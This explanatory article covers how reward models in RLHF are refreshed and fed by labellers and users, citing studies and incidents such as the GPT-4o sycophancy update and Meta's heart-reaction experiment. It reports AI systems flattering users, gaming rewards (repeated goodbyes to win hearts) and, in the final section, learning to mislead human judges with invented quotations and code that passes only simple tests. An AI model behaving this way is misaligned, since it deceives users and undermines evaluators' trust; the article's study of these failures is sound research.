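The formula applies to the models' parameters. Setting η to 1 continues from the last policy, and setting it to 0 restarts from the supervised model. Values in between keep part of what the policy has learned. This mixture improved steadily over the four rounds, and more so with the larger reward model, but it still performed worse than restarting and could not recover runs that had badly overoptimised. Restarting was the most robust option because it discards any overoptimisation from earlier rounds, but it also discards the useful part of earlier training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

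Gains shrank after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever the team kept from earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the gold model and the trained reward models, because two models can match on average but differ on the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the gap between the scores grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

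### What clean labels and small models leave untested

The prompts came from a dataset in *AlpacaFarm* by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023). They had also built simulated labellers and deliberately made them inconsistent, using 13 combinations of models and instructions and reversing 25% of the choices at random. A single GPT-4 judge without this variation agreed with people 65% of the time but gave qualitatively different results on overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues do not mention adding noise to their gold model's choices.

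Label noise could change which option is best. If either response is equally likely to be better, a label that is always right carries one bit of information, while one with a 25% chance of reversal carries only 0.19, so it takes about 5,300 noisy labels to match 1,000 clean ones. With human batches of the same size, a reward model trained only on the latest data would therefore be much weaker, which makes pooling more attractive. But the gold model's standards stay fixed, so the simulation could not show the harm that outdated labels do. The gold model can also reliably rank two very similar responses, which people find difficult, so with human labels the gains might shrink before the third round.

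The policies also trained for 6,000 steps with almost no penalty, which took them well past the point of overoptimisation, and the next round started from those damaged policies. The case against continuing from the last policy is much weaker for a team that stops training earlier. It is also unknown whether any of these results hold for a policy hundreds of times larger.

### Meta's chat characters

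Human evidence on pooling comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained labellers chose the more engaging of two responses. Each new reward model learned from all the comparisons so far, and the team tested four of them on batches from different dates in 2024. These are the results for comparisons in which labellers read an existing conversation and judged the final response:

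| Newest data in training | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was 56–62% accurate on the next batch, and its successor, trained on data from that batch, was 72–74% accurate on it. When labellers held the conversations themselves, accuracy on the next batch was only 50–55% and rose to 63–67% after retraining. Adding new data did not make the models worse on old batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing their guidelines as little as possible, which would also have prevented the conflict between old and new standards in the earlier example.

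The table is strong evidence that the reward models needed new data, but weaker evidence that they needed the old data, because the team did not train a reward model on the latest batch alone. The drop to near chance within a month or so is surprisingly large. Responses came from a changing pool of models, and a reward model might learn which model's style tends to win in a particular batch. That shortcut would raise its accuracy on test comparisons from the same batch.

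In a simulated experiment, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models trained on either or both of two kinds of data: first-round pairs labelled by the original reward model, and comparisons of the updated policy's responses with the previous policy's. The policy did best when the reward model trained on both, worse when it trained only on the comparisons between policies, and worse still when it trained only on the first-round pairs.

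Prompts can also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on recent conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, the policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement per active user. The two sets of conversations may have differed in more than age, and engagement is a poor measure of quality, but the result is a reason to replace old prompts even when keeping old comparisons.

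### An open recipe that continues from the last policy

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a full, reproducible recipe for three rounds. They could not afford human labels, so they got all their labels from a reward model trained on public preference datasets. They did not refresh the reward model between rounds.

In each round, an 8-billion-parameter policy answered 20,000 new prompts several times. It generated half of the responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7; temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. The reward model ranked the responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. The team then trained the policy with DPO on the new pairs and all the earlier ones.

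Dong and colleagues continued from the last policy, which took about half as long as restarting, and saw no loss of performance. The 2025 simulation had a different result, but its training also differed. Dong and colleagues made only two passes through the data in each round and kept the supervised model as the reference for DPO. The simulation penalized continued policies for moving away from where they started the current round, so the total distance they were allowed to move could grow over successive rounds.

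On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses and adjusts for length, the supervised model won 10.2% of comparisons, a version trained once with ordinary DPO won 22.5%, and the three-round version won 31.3%. The whole recipe worked, but it is unclear how much pooling contributed because the team did not report a version that discarded old pairs. The extra rounds also could not correct the reward model's mistakes, since the same model labelled every round.

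### How a policy's responses lose variety

Reinforcement learning can narrow a policy's responses surprisingly quickly. With the KL penalty from InstructGPT, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward is:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the supervised model and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the supervised model writes four kinds of answer equally often, and one kind scores 0.33 points more than each of the other three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer that kind to any other only 58% of the time, but if β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes it 90% of the time.

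Two random responses are of different kinds 75% of the time before training and 19% of the time afterwards, so the team needs about four times as many pairs to get the same number of useful contrasts. The share of pairs that compare two particular kinds of rare answer falls from 12.5% to 0.2%. If the reward model has underrated one of those kinds, labellers will seldom get a chance to correct the error.

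Mixing responses from different points in training, as Bai and colleagues did, restores some variety. So does raising the temperature, or picking the best and worst of several responses. All these methods still rely on the policy's own randomness to produce different responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) studies exploration bonuses, which give the policy extra reward for trying responses whose quality is uncertain.

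Measuring that uncertainty is difficult in a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid measuring it by changing how the reward model learns. They minimise:

loss on the comparisons − α × J*(r)

J*(r) is the highest penalised reward that any policy could earn if the reward function r were correct, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Two reward functions can fit the comparisons equally well but give different scores to an answer no labeller has judged. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them. The bonus favours the one that scores the answer higher, so the policy starts to write that answer and labellers can judge it. Adding the same amount to every score would also raise J*, so the method first fixes the average score of a reference set of responses at zero.

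Cen and colleagues prove that the method learns efficiently when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler case than a neural network. In practice, an exploration bonus sends the policy towards responses where the reward model is most uncertain and its mistakes are likely to be worst. This makes sense for collecting comparisons, but releasing the exploring policy without first retraining on the new labels would be risky.

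### Which pairs to label

A team can also generate many responses and choose which pairs are worth labelling, an approach called active selection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how the original version of reinforcement learning from human feedback trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

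Newer papers disagree about which pairs to pick. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because the answer is hardest to predict. A 2026 survey of the statistics, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the problem as experimental design, and a simple case shows why near-ties are not always best. Suppose the score depends on a single feature, such as how much relevant detail a response contains, and the team wants to know how much people value it. The information from one label is:

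p(1 − p) × z²

Here p is the chance that people prefer the first response and z is the difference in the feature. For a given z, a nearly tied pair is the most informative. But if two responses are tied because they are almost the same, z is close to zero and the label gives almost no information about the feature's value. If the team can choose z freely, the best pair has a score gap of 2.4, so people prefer the better response about 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.5 provides 13% as much information. Real reward models use many features at once, and the survey notes that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for neural networks.

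Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) found that pairs with large score gaps worked better in practice. They drew responses from 30 models, had an AI judge label the selected pairs, and trained a separate policy and reward model on each resulting dataset. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If A scores 1.0 ± 0.5, B scores 0.0 ± 0.5 and C scores −0.2 ± 1.5, the gap could be as large as 2.0 between A and B, and 3.2 between A and C. The rule picks A and C, partly because C's score is so uncertain.

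| Rule for choosing a pair | Policy's gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely to be good and one likely to be bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always one small and one large Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

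Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, and random selection already worked well for them, which suggests that they depend more on variety. DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models, supports this explanation because it produced the best policy and the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues did not test whether large-gap pairs help a reward model keep up with a changing policy. Pairs with one very poor response may not teach the reward model to rank the good responses that a trained policy mostly writes.

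Active selection helped much less when all the responses came from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and the policies had up to 7 billion parameters. The method had no consistent advantage over random selection, although it also favoured large gaps. One policy probably produces fewer large gaps than 30 different models do, so the range of responses may matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

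Active selection did help one model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When it trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. But each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long, which Oh and colleagues consider hard to justify. The extra time would matter less with human labellers, who can spend several minutes on a single pair.

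Meta's character project used simpler rules with its human labellers. Nie and colleagues filtered pairs by differences in features such as length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely on them. For reinforcement learning, they first chose the prompts with the lowest average reward. This selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because longer conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty. They switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in score, which avoids comparing scores across prompts.

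## Comparisons and ratings drawn from the deployed model's users

Once a developer releases a model, its users write far more prompts than any labelling project could, and some users give feedback on the responses. Developers can pay labellers to rate responses to these prompts, ask users to choose between two responses, or let users mark a single response with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an emoji.

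### Who judges, and what they know

| | Labellers rating real prompts | Users choosing between two responses | Users rating one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose standard | The developer's guidelines | The user's own | The user's own |
| Knowledge of the task | The prompt and sometimes some background, but not what the user had in mind | What they wanted, but often not whether the answer is true | The same, with no other response for comparison |
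| Main skew | Only users whose settings allow review | People willing to compare, or who visit a site for comparing models | The few who bother to react |

Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not notice that a confident response is wrong. A labeller can at least check the facts. Nieman Lab describes a woman who reviews anonymised chats from products like Meta AI and ChatGPT for Outlier, a company that supplies training data. If a user asked for a cover letter, she would check that it used the experience in the job description, made grammatical sense and had the right tone, but she couldn't tell whether the user would have been happy to send it.

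Users and labellers may also differ in how much they like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how strongly responses in three datasets agreed with the user. One dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. The others were Anthropic's 2022 data, collected from labellers playing the part of users, and Community Alignment, collected from people recruited in five countries to capture diverse values.

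When the user had made a valid factual claim, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Real users therefore seem more willing to reward agreement where it does harm. But the datasets also contain different prompts and different models' responses, and some of these figures may be based on little more than 100 examples, which would give a margin of error of around 14 points.

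### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a labeller reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses. Writing the summary first probably makes labellers settle on one interpretation of the prompt before the responses can influence them.

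According to one guide, responses should be accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show labellers training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. Users' ratings might not achieve either aim, since people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to mark it down.

The labellers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, and can remove too much or too little when there is little context. The guide tells labellers to escalate tasks that contain personal information, which they can only do after reading it.

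A better filter would not entirely solve the problem, because labellers often need the details that identify someone. For example, the employers named in a request for a cover letter may let the labeller work out who the applicant is, but if the filter removes them, the labeller can't judge whether the letter used them well.

Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, so they evidently didn't expect a person to read it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic also uses human review, but only for users who opt in. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on personalisation projects may access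 certain personal information.

In September 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Constantin reads the ruling to mean that OpenAI must do this even if it removes usernames, though the case was not about ChatGPT. In the United States, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

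Consent also affects what the reward model can learn. People who discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot probably have more reason to refuse to have their conversations reviewed, so labellers may see too few of the conversations where a bad answer does the most damage.

### From a single reaction to a reward

A choice between two responses fits the Bradley–Terry loss, but a thumbs up has no losing response to go with it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier instead. They worked at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a message. The reward model reads up to ten turns of conversation and the response, then produces a score s. Its loss is:

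−log σ(s) if the user gave a heart, and −log(1 − σ(s)) if not

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so collecting its 100,000 hearts would have taken roughly 100 million messages. Raising the share multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%, but the responses stay in the same order.

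A more serious problem is that single reactions involve no comparison. When a user compares two responses to the same prompt, the user's good mood applies to both and cancels out, but it can still affect a single reaction. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave one as they said goodbye. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by recognising conversations that are ending happily, whether or not the response was good.

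Refusals cause a similar problem. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified ones. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

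The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of their earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two separate changes each shift the total by 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4 points, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

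OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the update may have given the ratings a larger role rather than introduced them.

OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

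The A/B test could not have settled the matter because it partly measured the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. OpenAI says that such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A policy that had learned to earn approval through flattery would have passed easily. A developer that adds user ratings to the reward therefore needs at least one test that does not depend on users' immediate approval.

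OpenAI drew a similar lesson and said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and be willing to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some users before release and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Both accounts appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they describe plans rather than results.

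The evidence does not establish that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI reports testing the three changes separately and then all together. It does not report training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have shown whether the model became sycophantic anyway. Memory is a plausible alternative cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

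### A test that changed one weight

Han and colleagues ran a much better controlled experiment. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
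|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

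The 28% rise in hearts is clear, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Its error range is about 1% to 19%, and could be wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many of them.

The version of the chatbot that said "bye" most also received the most hearts, so more accurate predictions of hearts would not have prevented the goodbyes. The reward model's average score already had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions, none of them optimised for hearts. Refreshing the reward model would reduce the goodbyes only if users stopped rewarding them with hearts.

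The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But 10 points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. If the relationship held for small changes, the largest gain in the experiment, 0.028 percentage points, would raise those odds by about 0.02%. The relationship may also not be causal, since enthusiastic users may both give more hearts and return more often.

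Han and colleagues' experiment shows that giving modest weight to users' reactions can by itself change a model's manner and lower its helpfulness score. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment does not establish what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### How a released model affects later feedback

When a team refreshes a reward model with labellers' comparisons, it can keep the guidelines and the mix of prompts fairly steady while the policy changes. When the feedback comes from users, the released model can change both the prompts they send and the standard they judge responses by. If it answers personal questions warmly, users may ask it more of them. They may also get used to the warmth and rate a less warm successor lower. The next reward model is then trained on prompts and feedback that the previous policy influenced.

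Suppose 10% of messages are in companionship chats, and users give a heart to 0.5% of responses there and 0.05% elsewhere. Companionship chats then account for 53% of all hearts. If their share of messages doubles, they account for 71%, and the overall rate of hearts rises from 0.095% to 0.14%. The new model would appear far more popular, although users in both kinds of chat liked its responses no more than before.

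Random assignment protected Meta's experiment from some of this, because each version started with similar users. But the team counted hearts per prompt, so a version that kept affectionate users talking for longer could still have scored higher because those users sent a larger share of its prompts. The largest increases in hearts did come in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

There are signs of such drift in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk of this appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may be due to changes in the models,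 in who gave feedback, or in how much users trusted AI, and the data cannot separate these explanations. OpenAI likewise said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Both observations are consistent with a feedback loop, but neither proves one. A developer could test for it by keeping a random group of users on an old model for several months, then comparing their prompts and ratings with everyone else's. Replacing old prompts with recent ones, which raised engagement with Meta's AI characters, could strengthen such a loop if the recent prompts reflect the previous model's behavior.

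### Stated wishes, quick ratings and later judgements

Asking users what they want is not a reliable way to avoid these problems, because people's answers often don't match the responses they rate highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much seven qualities mattered to them before rating 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

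Participants who said they cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other people considered strong on it, so part of the mismatch may come from how researchers measure qualities such as creativity in a text. Specific requests were more informative than these stated priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. Still, adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of everyone's choices together.

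*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in what makes people want help with writing. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relationship with their choices, while the effort a task required had a correlation of 0.597 with them. Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06), so their main error was believing that urgency mattered.

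Ratings can also change after someone acts on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate certain conversations, such as one about planning a trip, right after they happen. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When trust changed, it usually fell, often after people had checked other sources.

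The result for trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Users rated six qualities through the extension, and if the team tested each separately, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time. The study is stronger evidence that delayed ratings are practical to collect than that trust usually falls.

Sharma and colleagues had far more data but no follow-up ratings. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation. Users were not offered alternative responses, so this does not show that they preferred the risky ones. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

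In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, for example to partners or relatives, and many soon wrote that they regretted it. One said, "it wasn't me". A delayed rating might have recorded their regret. Delayed ratings would have been less useful in another group of about 50 cases, where users had apparently adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed and acted on them, in some cases losing money or damaging relationships. Most of those users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended, so they would probably have rated it highly later too.

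## Errors that further comparisons repeat

New comparisons bring a reward model's scores back into line with what labellers choose, and random disagreement averages out over many labels. But when most labellers choose the wrong response for the same reason, the retrained reward model learns their mistake more accurately.

In the earlier example of a policy that pads its answers, labellers in the next round chose the shorter ones and the refresh worked. Suppose instead that 70% of labellers prefer a padded answer to a shorter one with the same content. Given enough comparisons, the reward model will score the padded answer 0.85 points higher. Taking a majority vote on each pair widens this gap because it makes the preference look stronger.

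Agreement rates don't reveal the problem either. If 90% of labellers prefer a false answer because it sounds right, two picked at random will agree 82% of the time, more often than InstructGPT's labellers did. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who agree may all be relying on surface features only loosely related to quality. Hidden pairs also miss the error if the researchers who set the answers were misled too. To find a shared error, a team has to compare labels with known facts, or change one feature of a response and see whether labellers' choices change.

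### Labellers' errors and the reward model's own

Some errors that appear to come from labellers come from the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to increase their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one feature at a time. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and the team compared the majority choices with those of reward models and AI judges.

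On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features (correlation with preference −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The likely source is a slight imbalance in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models apparently learned this as a general rule.

More data can correct this kind of error. After the team added pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost, reward models contradicted the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. However, the researchers chose which response should lose, so the method requires knowing the direction of the error in advance. The rewritten responses were also crude. One turned a plain sentence about exercise into a paragraph on "cardiovascular system functionality", and people who reject that may still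 favour length when the padding is less obvious.

### Longer answers

Yang and colleagues tested length more directly, with practising lawyers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate responses to 30 legal tasks. The lawyers preferred the response meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that response was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have preferred it for its length.

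Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again, with the lengths reversed. The excellent response stayed the same, and the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by the original difference in length. For example, if the excellent response had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points with an error range of 11 to 41.

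If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent response would win about 57% of the time at equal length. Length would then account for about two thirds of its original advantage. Yang and colleagues caution that not all of this effect is bias, since a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a memo may have changed its quality in other ways. There is also no independent proof that the "excellent" responses were better. Still, a preference that reverses when the lengths are reversed is poor evidence of quality. How much the responses differed in length mattered little in the original comparisons, which suggests that lawyers may have noticed which response was longer without considering how much longer it was.

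The effect also appears among clinicians. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians judged responses from 13 models, and found that the winning responses were systematically longer. Clinicians gave failing marks for accuracy to 49.6% of the longer responses in the data and 24.1% of the shorter ones. Length was clearly not a sign of accuracy, though it need not have caused the errors, since the longer responses may have answered harder cases.

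*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a smaller effect in other data, a "consistent but modest" length bias in human preferences. Even a bias of this size matters once a policy is trained to maximize a reward that includes it.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of response, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones.

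Crowdworkers made the opposite mistake with cautious responses, which they thought contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone isn't evidence of bias, since good answers may deserve to sound confident, but the missed errors are. The researchers who supplied the expert judgements expected this result, which weakens the evidence.

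Elhassan and colleagues provide more recent evidence about caution, though not about tone. Whether a response refused or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. In 45.3% of comparisons, clinicians rated the chosen response no better at handling uncertainty than the rejected one. They therefore didn't seem to penalize caution, but they often didn't reward it either. The study didn't vary how confident the responses sounded, so the 2023 effect could be just as strong among experts or could have disappeared.

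### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated how each feature affected labellers' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

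The same paper tested labellers on 266 common misconceptions. For each pair of responses, five crowdworkers chose between one that corrected the user and one that argued persuasively for the user's mistake. They could not look anything up, so they could not check either argument. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because the crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

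The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false response above a full correction 45% of the time. When it picked the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of its picks on those misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

The preference for agreement has persisted in some newer data but is weak overall. Across all the claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, the gap in favour of the more agreeable response was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The Anthropic figure comes from a new analysis of the 2022 labels, so only the other two datasets provide evidence on whether the effect persists with other people. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. Among Chatbot Arena's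 users, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

### Unchecked facts

In 2022, Anthropic's workers often chose responses with broken web links, which was also a shared error. Another thousand comparisons under the same conditions would have included more of these choices.

Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors also had little effect on quality scores. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, and another scored the texts' quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting the source lowered it much less, probably in part because the scorers had not noticed the errors.

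Elhassan and colleagues asked the same clinicians to choose a response and to rate both responses for accuracy and safety. The clinicians rated the chosen response no more accurate than the other in 39.0% of comparisons and no safer in 46.0%. Most of these cases were ties, in which it is reasonable to choose the clearer response. Clinicians chose the response they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had rated less safe in 4.0%.

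The paper also reports that "surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and safety did. But these features included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, and an incomplete answer can be medically serious. A more worrying possibility is that clinicians may have missed false statements. The design cannot detect this, because a clinician who misses a false statement will both choose the response and rate it as accurate, so the choice and the rating will not conflict.

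### Wrong answers that became more convincing

These experiments studied the errors people make when judging existing responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors more common. The team used PPO to train one policy that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. People then judged responses to 250 tasks from before and after training.

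For the stories, 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The team counted a false approval when someone accepted a wrong answer, and included only tasks that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

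| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approvals | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies were barely more accurate after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The story policy invented more believable quotations and statistics, and argued for its wrong answers more consistently. The programming policy wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tried. A policy trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

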